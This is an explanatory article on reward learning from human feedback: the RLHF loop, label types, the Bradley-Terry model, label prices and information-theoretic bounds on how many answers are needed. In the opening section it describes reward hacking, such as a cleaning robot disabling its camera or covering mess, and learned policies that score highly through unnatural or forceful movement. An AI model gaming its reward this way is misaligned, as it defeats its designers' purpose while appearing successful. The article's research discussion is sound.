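# Learning what people want from few answers: how the cost of human feedback shapes reward learning

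## What is reward learning, and why are human answers scarce?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns what a person wants from their judgements or behaviour, so programmers do not have to specify the goal completely. Engineers have used it to train robots, game-playing programs and chat assistants. To give a judgement, a person looks at something the system did and responds to it. People are slow and expensive compared with a program that can produce new behaviour around the clock, so much of the field's research aims to learn more from fewer answers.

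### Agents, policies and reward functions

The terms used in reward learning come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that produces these numbers, which are higher for what the person wants more. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing its next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole run of behaviour, or *trajectory*.

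*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the example of a fictional robot that cleans an office. An obvious reward function gives the robot a point for every mess it removes. The robot may then knock over a vase that stands in its quickest path, because doing so doesn't lower its reward. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but nobody can list everything else in the office that a robot can damage, such as walls and electrical sockets. If the designer instead rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can score well by disabling its camera or covering the mess with something opaque. This second kind of behaviour, which earns a high reward but defeats the designer's purpose, is usually called *reward hacking*.

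Careful designers have the same problem. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that success is often hard to define, and that a reward given only for success may leave the agent too little to learn from. So designers add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success, but the agent may collect those without ever finishing the task.

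Language models can now write reward functions as program code, and these often score better on benchmarks than human-written ones, but the policies trained on them can still behave in ways people don't want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, inspects the result and revises the code. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The raters were two of the paper's authors, a very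 small panel, though movement such as hopping backwards is easy to identify as unnatural.

One response is to help people write better reward functions. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) offers a guided procedure for choosing what the function should measure. But the weights come from the person's answers about which outcomes they prefer, so this way of writing a reward function still depends on human answers.

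The need to learn a reward is even clearer for a chat assistant, because no one has a formula for a good reply. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, a difference that reward learning relies on.

### The loop

A *reward model* is a learned estimate of a person's reward function, usually a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour and puts out a number. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the problem of making an agent follow its user's intentions into two parts: learning the reward function from the user's feedback, and training a policy to maximise it. In the general procedure that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the two parts alternate:

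1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system stores the trajectories.
2. The system shows a person some of this behaviour and asks for a judgement. The question is a *query* and the answer a *label*.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the labels it has so far.
4. Reinforcement learning retrains the policy, with the reward model supplying the rewards. The new policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

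This procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The person does not have to watch the agent continuously, because the reward model scores everything the agent does while the person provides labels at their own pace. A few hundred judgements can therefore guide a much longer training run.

One round of labelling is seldom enough. A robot that has stopped breaking vases may start sweeping loose papers into the bin, and if the early labels covered no such behaviour, the reward model's score for it is a guess. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including behaviour it rates highly by mistake. Some newer methods for language models skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, but someone still has to collect those labels.

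### Kinds of answer

The simplest label is a score. A person watches the robot clean and gives it six out of ten, or a thumbs-up. People find it hard to score consistently because they have nothing to compare a single run with. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in an early essay, *Efficient feedback*, that judges may also want to become stricter as a system improves, and the old scores then need adjusting.

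In a comparison, a person sees two behaviours and is asked which is better. This question still makes sense however good the robot becomes. In the most common version, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, the person watches two short clips. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, comparisons are easier to give than ratings and less subjective. But each one provides little information, and they become awkward when the two runs began in very different circumstances.

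In a demonstration, the person does the task or steers the robot through it. The person must be able to do the task well, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. In a correction, the person changes what the robot did, for instance by pushing its arm away from a vase.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these answers as choices from a set of options, and assumes that the person tends to choose an option that does well under their reward function. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have performed, and in a correction, all the pushes the person could have given. Even switching the robot off counts as choosing to have it stand still rather than do whatever it was about to do.

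Their example is a small grid with a rug between the robot and its goal. The unknown reward function has three weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. Suppose a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, and both paths end at the goal. This comparison rules out every reward function that rewards walking over the rug, but it gives no information about the value of reaching the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, because the person also chose it over paths that never reached the goal and paths that grazed the rug. But to use this extra information, the system has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward function.

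*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward function than demonstrations or corrections do. This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' example, which concerns a single answer, because the theorem covers everything that comparisons could ever reveal. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two with different starting points, whereas a demonstration only ranks the best behaviour above the alternatives from the same start. Comparisons therefore reveal more when answers are unlimited, but with a small *label budget*, the total number of answers a system may request, one demonstration can be worth several comparisons.

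### From comparisons to rewards

People do not compare things with perfect consistency, so the system needs a rule that connects rewards to the chance of each answer. Nearly all work on comparisons uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For two behaviours A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

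If the robot's careful run has a reward of 3 and its hasty run a reward of 2, the difference is 1, and the person prefers the careful run about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every run would change none of these figures. Jeon and colleagues also multiply the rewards by a coefficient, β, which represents how reliably the person picks the better option. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every difference.

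Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, starting from the answers and searching for rewards that would have made them likely. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current reward model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses the careful run and 1.31 if they choose the hasty one. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of the penalties. *RENEW* (2026) still uses this method, with a label of 0.5 for a tie.

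The formula also implies that answers are noisy, which is one reason they run out quickly. When two options differ in reward by 1, a person picks the worse one 27% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers only reduces this error to 18%, even if the answers are independent. Some of the variation between answers may not be error, because people want different things. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* largely agreed on whether a policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but agreed much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). A single reward model fitted to both raters' answers would treat their disagreement as noise.

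### Why a person cannot label everything

Having a person score every action in place of a reward function is usually impractical, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, because it takes too much effort, the agent would have to wait for each score, and people cannot score consistently. In an interview with Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano remarked that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision that a machine made in one second. At two hours per evaluation, a full-time evaluator would need more than three years to judge one hour of such a machine's decisions.

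Labels also go out of date. As Christiano explained in *Efficient feedback*, researchers can label a set of photographs once and train many image classifiers on it. But feedback on behaviour is tied to the system that produced it. A new question-answering program gives different answers from the old one, and the same program gives different answers after a week of training, so researchers have to keep collecting feedback. Lambert's textbook, which describes practice in 2026, still lists this need for fresh labels as one of the two main challenges with preference data, alongside the cost and complexity of collecting it.

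Christiano, who called the field "AI control" at the time (as in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*), thought that training methods tend to be safer the more they involve people, so expensive feedback puts the safer methods at a disadvantage. He thought the expense might be a long-term obstacle to using them and was already an obstacle to experiments. He gave no cost figures, and he was hopeful about remedies such as learned evaluators and better-chosen questions. Kwon (2023), in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Scaling human feedback*, raises a similar concern, describing the existing ways of getting human feedback as "becoming unsustainable" because of their cost and the effort they demand.

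Amodei and colleagues used the name *scalable oversight* for the problem that arises when a designer can check the true objective, but checking takes too much time or money to do often. For the cleaning robot, the true objective might be how happy the user would be after studying the office for a few hours. During training, the robot has to rely on signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt or the look on the user's face. It should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and it can ask people whether they have lost anything, but not about every object. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying a simplified version in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions, while researchers judge it by its reward on all of them. A first experiment might reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes and measure how much slower the agent learns.

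The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it as supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's, while *AI Alignment* (2023) traces it both to the cost of frequent evaluation and to the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. A forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, defends something close to the 2016 sense. It argues that in the central cases people could understand any one action given enough time, but there are too many actions. The cost of evaluation and the difficulty of judging behaviour call for different remedies, since asking fewer and better questions saves people time but does little to help them judge answers they don't understand.

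In *active learning*, the system chooses its own queries to reach a given level of performance with as few labels as possible. To test whether choosing queries helps, researchers compare the system with a *random baseline*, an otherwise identical system that picks its queries at random. Many of these experiments replace people with a *simulated user*, a program that answers from a known reward function or with a language model.

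Simulated users are cheap enough for researchers to repeat an experiment many times. Using them also avoids the delays, interface design and variable answers that Kaufmann and colleagues list among the difficulties of collecting feedback from people. When the answers come from a known reward function, researchers can measure exactly how well the final policy performs on that function, which they cannot do for a real person. But a simulated user that follows the Bradley-Terry formula makes only the kind of error that the reward model already allows for, while real people can make other errors too.

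## How much does it cost to find out what someone wants?

The minimum cost of learning a reward function is the price of an answer multiplied by the smallest number of answers that could be enough. That number is the amount of information the system needs divided by the amount each answer can provide. Real projects cost far more, partly because most questions yield less information than they could.

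### The price of one answer

Crowd workers judging short items are the cheapest source of labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people on the recruitment platform Prolific £9 an hour to look for hate speech in TikTok comments. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each, and a quarter of that was the platform's fee. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared how well different groups label the opinions in a text. Three crowd labels for one example cost 41p with fees, or about 14p a label.

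Judgements of chatbots can be as cheap. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid 530 people £12 an hour to talk to four language models and judge them. The sessions took 52 minutes on average, so the pay came to about £5,500 for 67,821 judgements, or about 8p each. But people made about eight judgements per conversation, such as ranking it against the others and scoring how engaging it was, so each conversation cost about 65p.

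*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models for language models, estimates that one comparison between two responses cost 10 to 70 cents. Each comparison took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than twenty trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week.

Prices rise when the judge must be an expert or has to explain the answer. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), programmers earned €14 an hour for saying which of two pieces of code they preferred. When they also had to give reasons, they earned about €15 an hour and were expected to judge six pairs an hour, or €2.50 a pair. Some professions charge much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. At six pairs an hour, a lawyer would cost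 about $67 a pair.

The time an answer takes can matter more than the hourly rate. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long videos, paid crowd workers $8.23 an hour to choose between two answers to a question about such videos. That was about a third less than the people who labelled TikTok comments earned, but each choice took a median of 7 to 11 minutes. Each one therefore cost between $0.96 and $1.51, or 12 to 18 times as much as a label for a comment.

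### How much information an answer carries

Information theory measures information in *bits*. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question were equally likely beforehand, the answer yields one bit, which is enough to halve the number of possibilities. A comparison has two possible answers and so yields at most one bit, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021).

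Mistakes reduce this amount. If a person picks the option they really prefer with probability p, whatever the question, their answer carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

An answer that is 90% reliable carries at most 0.53 bits, one that is 75% reliable carries at most 0.19, and one that is 55% reliable carries at most 0.007. The share of information lost is larger than the error rate because the system does not know which answers are wrong.

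An answer that is 90% reliable can carry 2.8 times as much information as one that is 75% reliable, so it may be worth paying a better judge up to 2.8 times as much per answer. In *PlaylistEval*, the researchers built each pair to have a better and a worse answer, and 93% of the ratings favoured the one they intended to be better, which corresponds to at most 0.63 bits per rating. But people may be less consistent on questions of taste.

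Asking several people the same question uses budget that could go to new questions. If three people answer independently and are each 75% reliable, the majority of their answers to one question carries at most 0.38 bits, while their answers to three different questions could carry up to 0.57 bits. Researchers often pay for repeated answers anyway because they want few errors in their data. For much of the data behind *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores images by how much people like them, 9 to 19 people judged each pair of images. The team trained only on pairs for which its confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Each annotator also had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly before starting.

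### A worked bill

Suppose a robot's reward function is a weighted sum of ten known features of its behaviour, such as its speed and its distance from the rug. Each weight can take one of ten values, and all combinations are equally likely at the start. There are 10¹⁰ possible reward functions, so identifying the right one takes log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2 bits. Even with perfect answers, the robot needs at least 34 comparisons. It needs at least 63 if the answers are 90% reliable and 177 if they are 75% reliable.

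The table below combines these counts with the prices above. The lawyer's price assumes six judgements an hour.

| Kind of judgement | Price per answer | Minimum bill at 90% reliability | Minimum bill at 75% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short comment, crowd worker | $0.083 | $5 | $15 |
| Two chatbot responses, trained annotator | $0.10–0.70 | $6–44 | $18–124 |
| Two answers about a long video, crowd worker | $0.96–1.51 | $60–95 | $170–267 |
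| Two pieces of code with reasons, programmer | €2.50 | €158 | €443 |
| Legal work, lawyer at $400 an hour | $67 | $4,200 | $11,800 |

These figures are lower bounds because they assume that every answer carries as much information as its reliability allows. That requires the system to assign equal probability to both answers before it asks. If it already assigns a 90% probability to the user preferring one path, even a perfectly reliable answer carries only 0.47 bits on average. To keep asking such questions, the system must also find pairs of behaviours that divide the remaining reward functions in half, and the robot may be unable to produce them. A person's reliability also varies between questions, and under the Bradley-Terry model it falls towards 50% as the two options become equally good.

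The largest simplification is assuming that the robot already knows which ten features matter. A neural reward model for a chatbot has to learn from examples what makes a reply clear or rude, across every subject users might raise. On the other hand, many slightly different reward functions lead to the same path, so a robot may be able to behave well without knowing all ten weights precisely. In that case it would need fewer than the 33 bits required to learn the weights.

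Actual datasets are thousands of times larger than the robot's 63 answers. *HPSv3* used 1.17 million comparisons. At nine labels per pair and 8.3 cents per label, a million pairs would cost about $750,000. Lambert estimates that companies spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars to get the most out of human data, and puts a smaller contract with a data supplier at about $500,000. Such a contract might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers tend to throw out more of the early batches, while they and the supplier are still refining the instructions. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never contributes to a final model.

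### What choosing the questions can save

A simple case shows how a system can ask fewer questions by choosing them well. Suppose the cleaning robot has to find out how long a detour its user would accept to keep the rug clean. The user has a fixed limit between 0 and 100 seconds and always answers correctly. The robot first asks whether the user would rather wait 50 seconds or have it drive over the rug. If the user would rather wait, the limit is above 50, and the robot asks about 75 next. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions narrow it to 100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8 seconds.

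If the robot instead picks its waiting times at random, most questions soon become useless. Once it knows that the limit is between 30 and 40 seconds, it learns nothing by asking about 80 seconds. After n random questions, the nearest waiting times it has tried on either side of the limit are each about 100/n seconds away, which leaves a range of about 200/n seconds. Narrowing the range to one second therefore takes about 200 questions.

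The gap between chosen and random questions grows with the precision required. On a line of length 1, shrinking the range to width w takes about log₂(1/w) chosen questions or 2/w random ones. In the robot's case, shrinking the range to a hundredth of a second takes 14 chosen questions or about 20,000 random ones.

This is a best case, because real people make mistakes and are least reliable on the questions this method ends up asking. Someone whose limit is 37 seconds can easily say whether they would wait 80 seconds, but may answer almost at random when the robot asks about 36 or 38. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range. The robot can repeat each question to guard against this, but if answers are only 55% reliable, each carries at most 0.007 bits, so even the robot's 33 bits would take at least 4,600 answers.

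### Guarantees when answers are noisy

Whether large reductions in feedback are still possible in theory depends on what one assumes about close calls. Kong and Yang (2023) proved in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* that they are possible if there are no close calls.

In their method, the agent first explores its surroundings without reward. The system then picks some of the recorded situations and actions for a person to label as good or bad. For each pick, it considers all the models of the person's answers that would still be plausible after the earlier picks were labeled, and chooses the case on which those models could differ most. This calculation does not depend on the labels, so the system can choose all its questions in advance and send them in one batch. It then fits a model to the labels and works out a policy from the recorded exploration.

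The number of labels needed grows in proportion to

H × d² / Δ²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps in one run of the task and d measures how complicated the person's answers can be. For a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. Δ is the margin by which the person's reliability exceeds 50% on every question, so a person who is always at least 80% reliable has a margin of 0.3.

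This formula does not depend on how close the final policy must come to the best one. In standard reinforcement learning, the number of times the agent must look up its reward grows with the square of the precision required. Kong and Yang avoid this growth because their rewards are only 0 or 1. Once the system has determined which side of 50% each answer falls on, it has the exact reward, so further precision requires more exploration by the agent but no more labels.

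The result assumes that the true pattern of the person's answers is among the models the system considers, and that d is finite. In the version where the agent explores for itself, its surroundings must also either have a limited number of states or follow a particular linear model. The margin is the most restrictive assumption. It is plausible when a person judges whether a robot has landed a backflip, one of the paper's examples. It fails for the detour question, because a user asked about a wait at their exact limit has no preference and answers at random.

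A smaller margin also requires more labels. Lowering the person's reliability from 80% to 55% reduces the margin Δ from 0.3 to 0.05 and multiplies the number of labels in the formula by 36. More labels really are needed in this case, because the information in a nearly random answer also shrinks with the square of the margin. The d² factor is less plausible as a practical estimate. With ten features and a margin of 0.3, the formula gives about 1,100 labels for every step of the task, before constants and logarithms. The formula is more useful for predicting how the number of labels grows than for deciding how many to collect.

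In Kong and Yang's own simulation, a system that chose which labels to request needed about 70 to bring the policy within 0.02 of the best possible reward, compared with about 200 for one that did not choose. This reduction of nearly two thirds is much smaller than the one in the detour example. The simulated teacher followed the theorem's assumptions.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model and accounts for how close the two responses in each pair are in reward. The pairs are fixed in advance, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The goal is to correctly predict the better response in every pair, with high probability. Exact ties are not allowed, but near-ties are, and the number of labels needed depends on how many near-ties there are and how they relate to the other pairs.

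One method asks only about pairs whose order is still in doubt. Suppose the system estimates that one response in a pair is better by 3 points, give or take 2, and that in a second pair the difference is 0.1 points, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear. In the second pair, either response could still be better, so a question about that pair is more useful. Several earlier methods would choose the first pair because they select only by the width of the uncertainty.

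The central quantity in their bound is

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs of (variance of the estimated reward difference) / (true reward difference)²,

where λ is a way of dividing the questions among the pairs. In other words, the difficulty of the whole problem is that of its hardest pair once the questions have been divided as well as possible. Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound that applies to every method with the same guarantee. Apart from logarithms and the cost of a warm-up phase, their algorithm comes within a constant factor of it. The factor is about 3 if the largest reward difference is 3, and about 19 if it is 5.

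In the paper's example, d unrelated pairs all have a reward difference of 1, except for one with a small difference ε. A method that spreads its questions evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it asks about the easy pairs as often as the hard one. A method that drops each pair once its order is clear needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200. The second method saves labels only on the easy pairs, so if all 100 differences were 0.1, both methods would need about 10,000.

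Zhao and Jun tested a simpler version, which always selects the pair furthest from being settled, on existing human comparisons of chatbot replies. In 50 runs with different splits of the data, it predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. They also used the resulting reward models to pick the best of eight new replies, and two larger reward models judged the choices. Their method did better on average, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. The test only involved learning a weighted sum of features from a fixed language model, not training a whole network.

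The algorithm that comes with the general guarantee was tested only in a modified form and only on artificial data. It settled the order of more pairs than any other algorithm tested, but with budgets of about 10,000 and 20,000 labels for just 100 pairs. Forty of the pairs were so close that a person would choose the better option only 51% or 52% of the time.

### Richer answers

A system can also get more information from each question by changing the form of the answer. Wilde and colleagues replaced the choice between two robot behaviours with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. An answer on a slider with 21 positions could carry up to 4.4 bits, though people do not place the slider precisely enough to convey that much.

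They tested the slider in a driving simulation with ten features and 284 simulated users. For comparison, other runs offered three answers: prefer A, prefer B or about equal. The table gives the alignment between the learned and true weights after 20 questions, where 1 means the learned weights are in exactly the right proportions. Information gain means asking the question expected to reduce the system's uncertainty most, and maximum regret means asking about behaviours that would lead to poor results if the system confused them.

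| How the system picked its questions | Three-way choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |

When the answers were choices, selecting questions by information gain instead of at random raised the alignment by 0.13. Keeping the random questions and switching to a slider raised it by 0.11, and doing both raised it by 0.22. The effect on the car's behaviour was smaller. Even with random questions and simple choices, the car earned 94% of the best possible reward. The slider raised this to 97%, and combining the slider with either of the two selection rules raised it to 100%.

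Wilde and colleagues then asked people to teach a robot arm how to serve a drink in two studies, with 18 and 14 participants. After ten questions, the slider answers predicted people's later answers better than the choices did. However, participants' ratings of the robot's learned behaviour did not differ significantly between the two formats, and they found the slider slightly harder to use. The studies compared equal numbers of questions, so if a slider takes longer to answer, it loses some of its advantage. The slider answers were also less precise than in the simulation, and the researchers had to assume errors three and a half times as large.

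Another way to get more information is to ask for a reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), a person compares two ways of driving a car and then says which feature was most responsible for their preference, such as the car's speed or its distance from other cars. With seven features, this *feature query* could add at most 2.8 bits to the information from the comparison. The system assumes that people tend to name the feature that accounts for the largest part of the difference in reward. If someone names distance from other cars, this therefore suggests that the feature has a large weight, or that the two drives differed greatly in it.

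The extra question also seemed to make the comparisons more reliable. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated the reliability coefficient β at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with feature queries. At a reward difference of 0.5, people would therefore choose the better drive 69% of the time with plain comparisons and 94% of the time with feature queries. Thinking about features may have helped people compare, but the system had also chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to judge.

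Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In new traffic situations, they preferred the car that had learned from feature queries 74% of the time. The test favored feature queries, because each one requires two answers. A fairer test of effort would have allowed up to 40 plain comparisons for the 20 feature queries. However, the students said they were willing to do the extra work.

Feature queries require features that a person can understand, which rules out much of what a neural network learns for itself. People also need to be able to say that they do not know. In one set of simulations, letting users skip the feature question when unsure raised the probability that the system assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. But the probability fell to 0.23 when Basu and colleagues programmed the system to account for these skips in choosing its questions, because the more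 realistic model of the user led to worse questions.

### Longer work costs more to judge

Richer answers do little to reduce the time a person spends reading or watching before answering. If a judge skims a long essay to save time, the answer becomes less reliable, so the time spent per bit of information may not fall. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people can judge work reliably only up to a certain length, and ask how a system can learn to produce something longer.

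Yan and Lipton divide the work between policies. One policy plans an essay by choosing its arguments, and others write out each argument. If an essay has ten arguments of twenty sentences each, a person judges at most twenty sentences at a time instead of two hundred. When people give numerical scores, they only need to score the parts, because the system can add those scores to evaluate a plan. They prove that the reward lost through imperfect parts adds up rather than multiplying as the essay gets longer.

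When feedback consists of comparisons, judging the parts may not be enough. A person who compares two drafts of the same argument shows which draft is better, but not whether the essay should have used a different argument. In some cases no number of such comparisons can settle this, so the person must also compare whole plans. They can judge a plan by how well the system currently writes each part, which requires keeping track of its abilities, or they can imagine that every part is written perfectly. Imagining perfect parts is easier but introduces a bias, because the system cannot yet write that well. Halving the error that comes from the parts then takes 16 times as many comparisons of parts, instead of four times as many.

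These results are purely theoretical, and they depend on dividing the task well. Someone has to supply the possible goals for each part, and the system must be able to achieve them. The finished essay can only be as good as the best one those goals allow.

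## When is another question worth its price?

Suppose doctors are comparing two cheap treatments, but each additional patient costs £5,000 because specialists have to judge whether the treatment worked. After 200 patients, the average results are almost the same. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) uses this example to ask when the trial should stop because another result is no longer worth £5,000. Standard reinforcement learning cannot take that price into account, because the agent sees its reward for free after every action.

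*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) defines the problem of the same name. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to incur a fixed *query cost*, c, to see the resulting reward. Unseen rewards still count towards its total. The agent tries to maximise its total reward minus its total query cost, so it should learn about the reward function only as far as this helps it act better.

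This version of the problem assumes that answers arrive immediately and that the agent can ask only about what it has just done. Keeping a person ready to answer at any moment may be expensive even when the agent asks nothing, and Krueger and colleagues suggest that c could vary with the situation to reflect this.

### Counting questions as lost reward

The simplest case is a *multi-armed bandit*, in which the agent chooses repeatedly from a few options (the "arms") whose average rewards it does not know. Researchers score the agent by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. With query costs, the regret over n rounds is

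Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c·Qₜ) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to n.

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent asks to see that reward and 0 if it does not. E is the expected value. Suppose the best option averages 0.7, another averages 0.5, and each question subtracts 2 from the agent's total reward. Choosing the worse option loses an average of 0.2 per round, so one question loses as much as ten wrong choices.

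In a bandit problem, the agent only has to decide when to stop asking questions, because once it has stopped for good reason, it should never start again. It learns nothing without asking, and fewer rounds remain in which to use an answer, so a question that wasn't worth asking before is worth even less later.

### What an answer is worth

The standard rule from decision theory is to ask another question if the *expected value of sample information* exceeds c. To calculate this value, the agent works out what it would do after each possible answer and how much reward it would expect. It averages these rewards, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the reward it expects from acting now.

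An answer is therefore worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer was. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to software assistants, notes that a question cannot have positive information value if its answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the agent may do, or the value of its later actions. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting board in chess. Every game begins there, so a player gains nothing by learning how much reward that position carries.

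An agent that applies the rule to one question at a time can stop asking too early. Suppose a cleaning robot can use method A or method B. A has a known value of 0.5 per use. B is worth 1 per use if the user likes it, which has a 20% chance, and nothing otherwise. The robot will clean 100 more times. Before it starts, it can ask the user about B, and each answer has an independent 75% chance of being right.

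Without asking, the robot should choose A, which will earn 50, because B would earn 20 on average. The first answer is favourable to B with probability 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. If it is, the chance that the user likes B rises to 0.15/0.35, or 43%.

| Answers so far | Chance that the user likes B | Expected reward from B | Reward from A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 | 50 | A |
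| One unfavourable | 8% | 8 | 50 | A |
| One favourable | 43% | 43 | 50 | A |
| Two favourable | 69% | 69 | 50 | B |

The robot chooses A after either possible first answer, so the expected value of one answer is zero. A robot that looks only one answer ahead will not ask, even if the question costs only a penny.

Two favourable answers do change the choice. They occur with probability 0.1625 and raise the expected reward from 50 to 69.2, so asking twice is worth 0.1625 × 19.2 ≈ 3.1 before costs. The robot can save money by asking the second question only if the first answer is favourable. It then asks 1.35 questions on average and can pay up to 3.1/1.35 ≈ 2.3 for each. If it can ask more than two questions when the answers justify it, it should start asking at any price below about 2.7.

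So the value of a question can rise as answers come in. The first answer is worth nothing by itself, but after a favourable first answer, the second is worth 8.9. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove that the value of information does not always have diminishing returns, because an agent may need several observations before it has enough reason to change its action. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) describes the same effect. When measurements are very noisy, the value of repeating them follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelling off.

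Economists have studied a similar effect since Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a very small amount of information may be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that this depends on how one measures the amount. Under his measure, returns diminish, and even a little information has some value in any non-trivial decision. But the robot in the example cannot choose the form its information takes, because it can only get whole answers that are 75% reliable.

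Looking further ahead can help even when answers contain no noise. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents ask a question only if the expected improvement from that one answer exceeds its cost. The language model estimates what the user might want and how the user would reply. In one test, the agent has to identify one of 100 animals through yes-or-no questions and earns 1 for a correct guess. If all the animals are equally likely, the first answer only raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. If each question costs 0.05, an agent that calculated exactly but looked only one answer ahead would never begin, although seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal and earn it 1 for a total cost of 0.35.

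Even so, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and price. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. Looking one answer ahead does less harm when a single reliable answer can change the decision, as when a shopper states the size they need.

Calculating the best plan exactly is possible only for tiny problems, so larger ones require approximations. For K options with rewards of 0 or 1 and n rounds, Krueger and colleagues estimate that there are about n^(2K) situations to consider. With 100 rounds, that is 100 million for two options and 10²⁰ for five.

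### Why common exploration methods never pay

Reinforcement learning already has well-tested ways to decide when to try something unfamiliar. One is *optimism*, in which the agent acts as if each uncertain option were as good as it could plausibly be. Another is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a reward function at random, in proportion to how likely it is, and acts as if it were true.

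An agent can't use either method to decide when to pay. As Schulze and Evans explain, both temporarily treat one reward function as known, and an agent that knows the reward function never has a reason to pay to see rewards. Agents that learn the value of each action by trial and error also learn not to pay, because taking an action and paying to see its reward always earns c less than taking the same action without paying.

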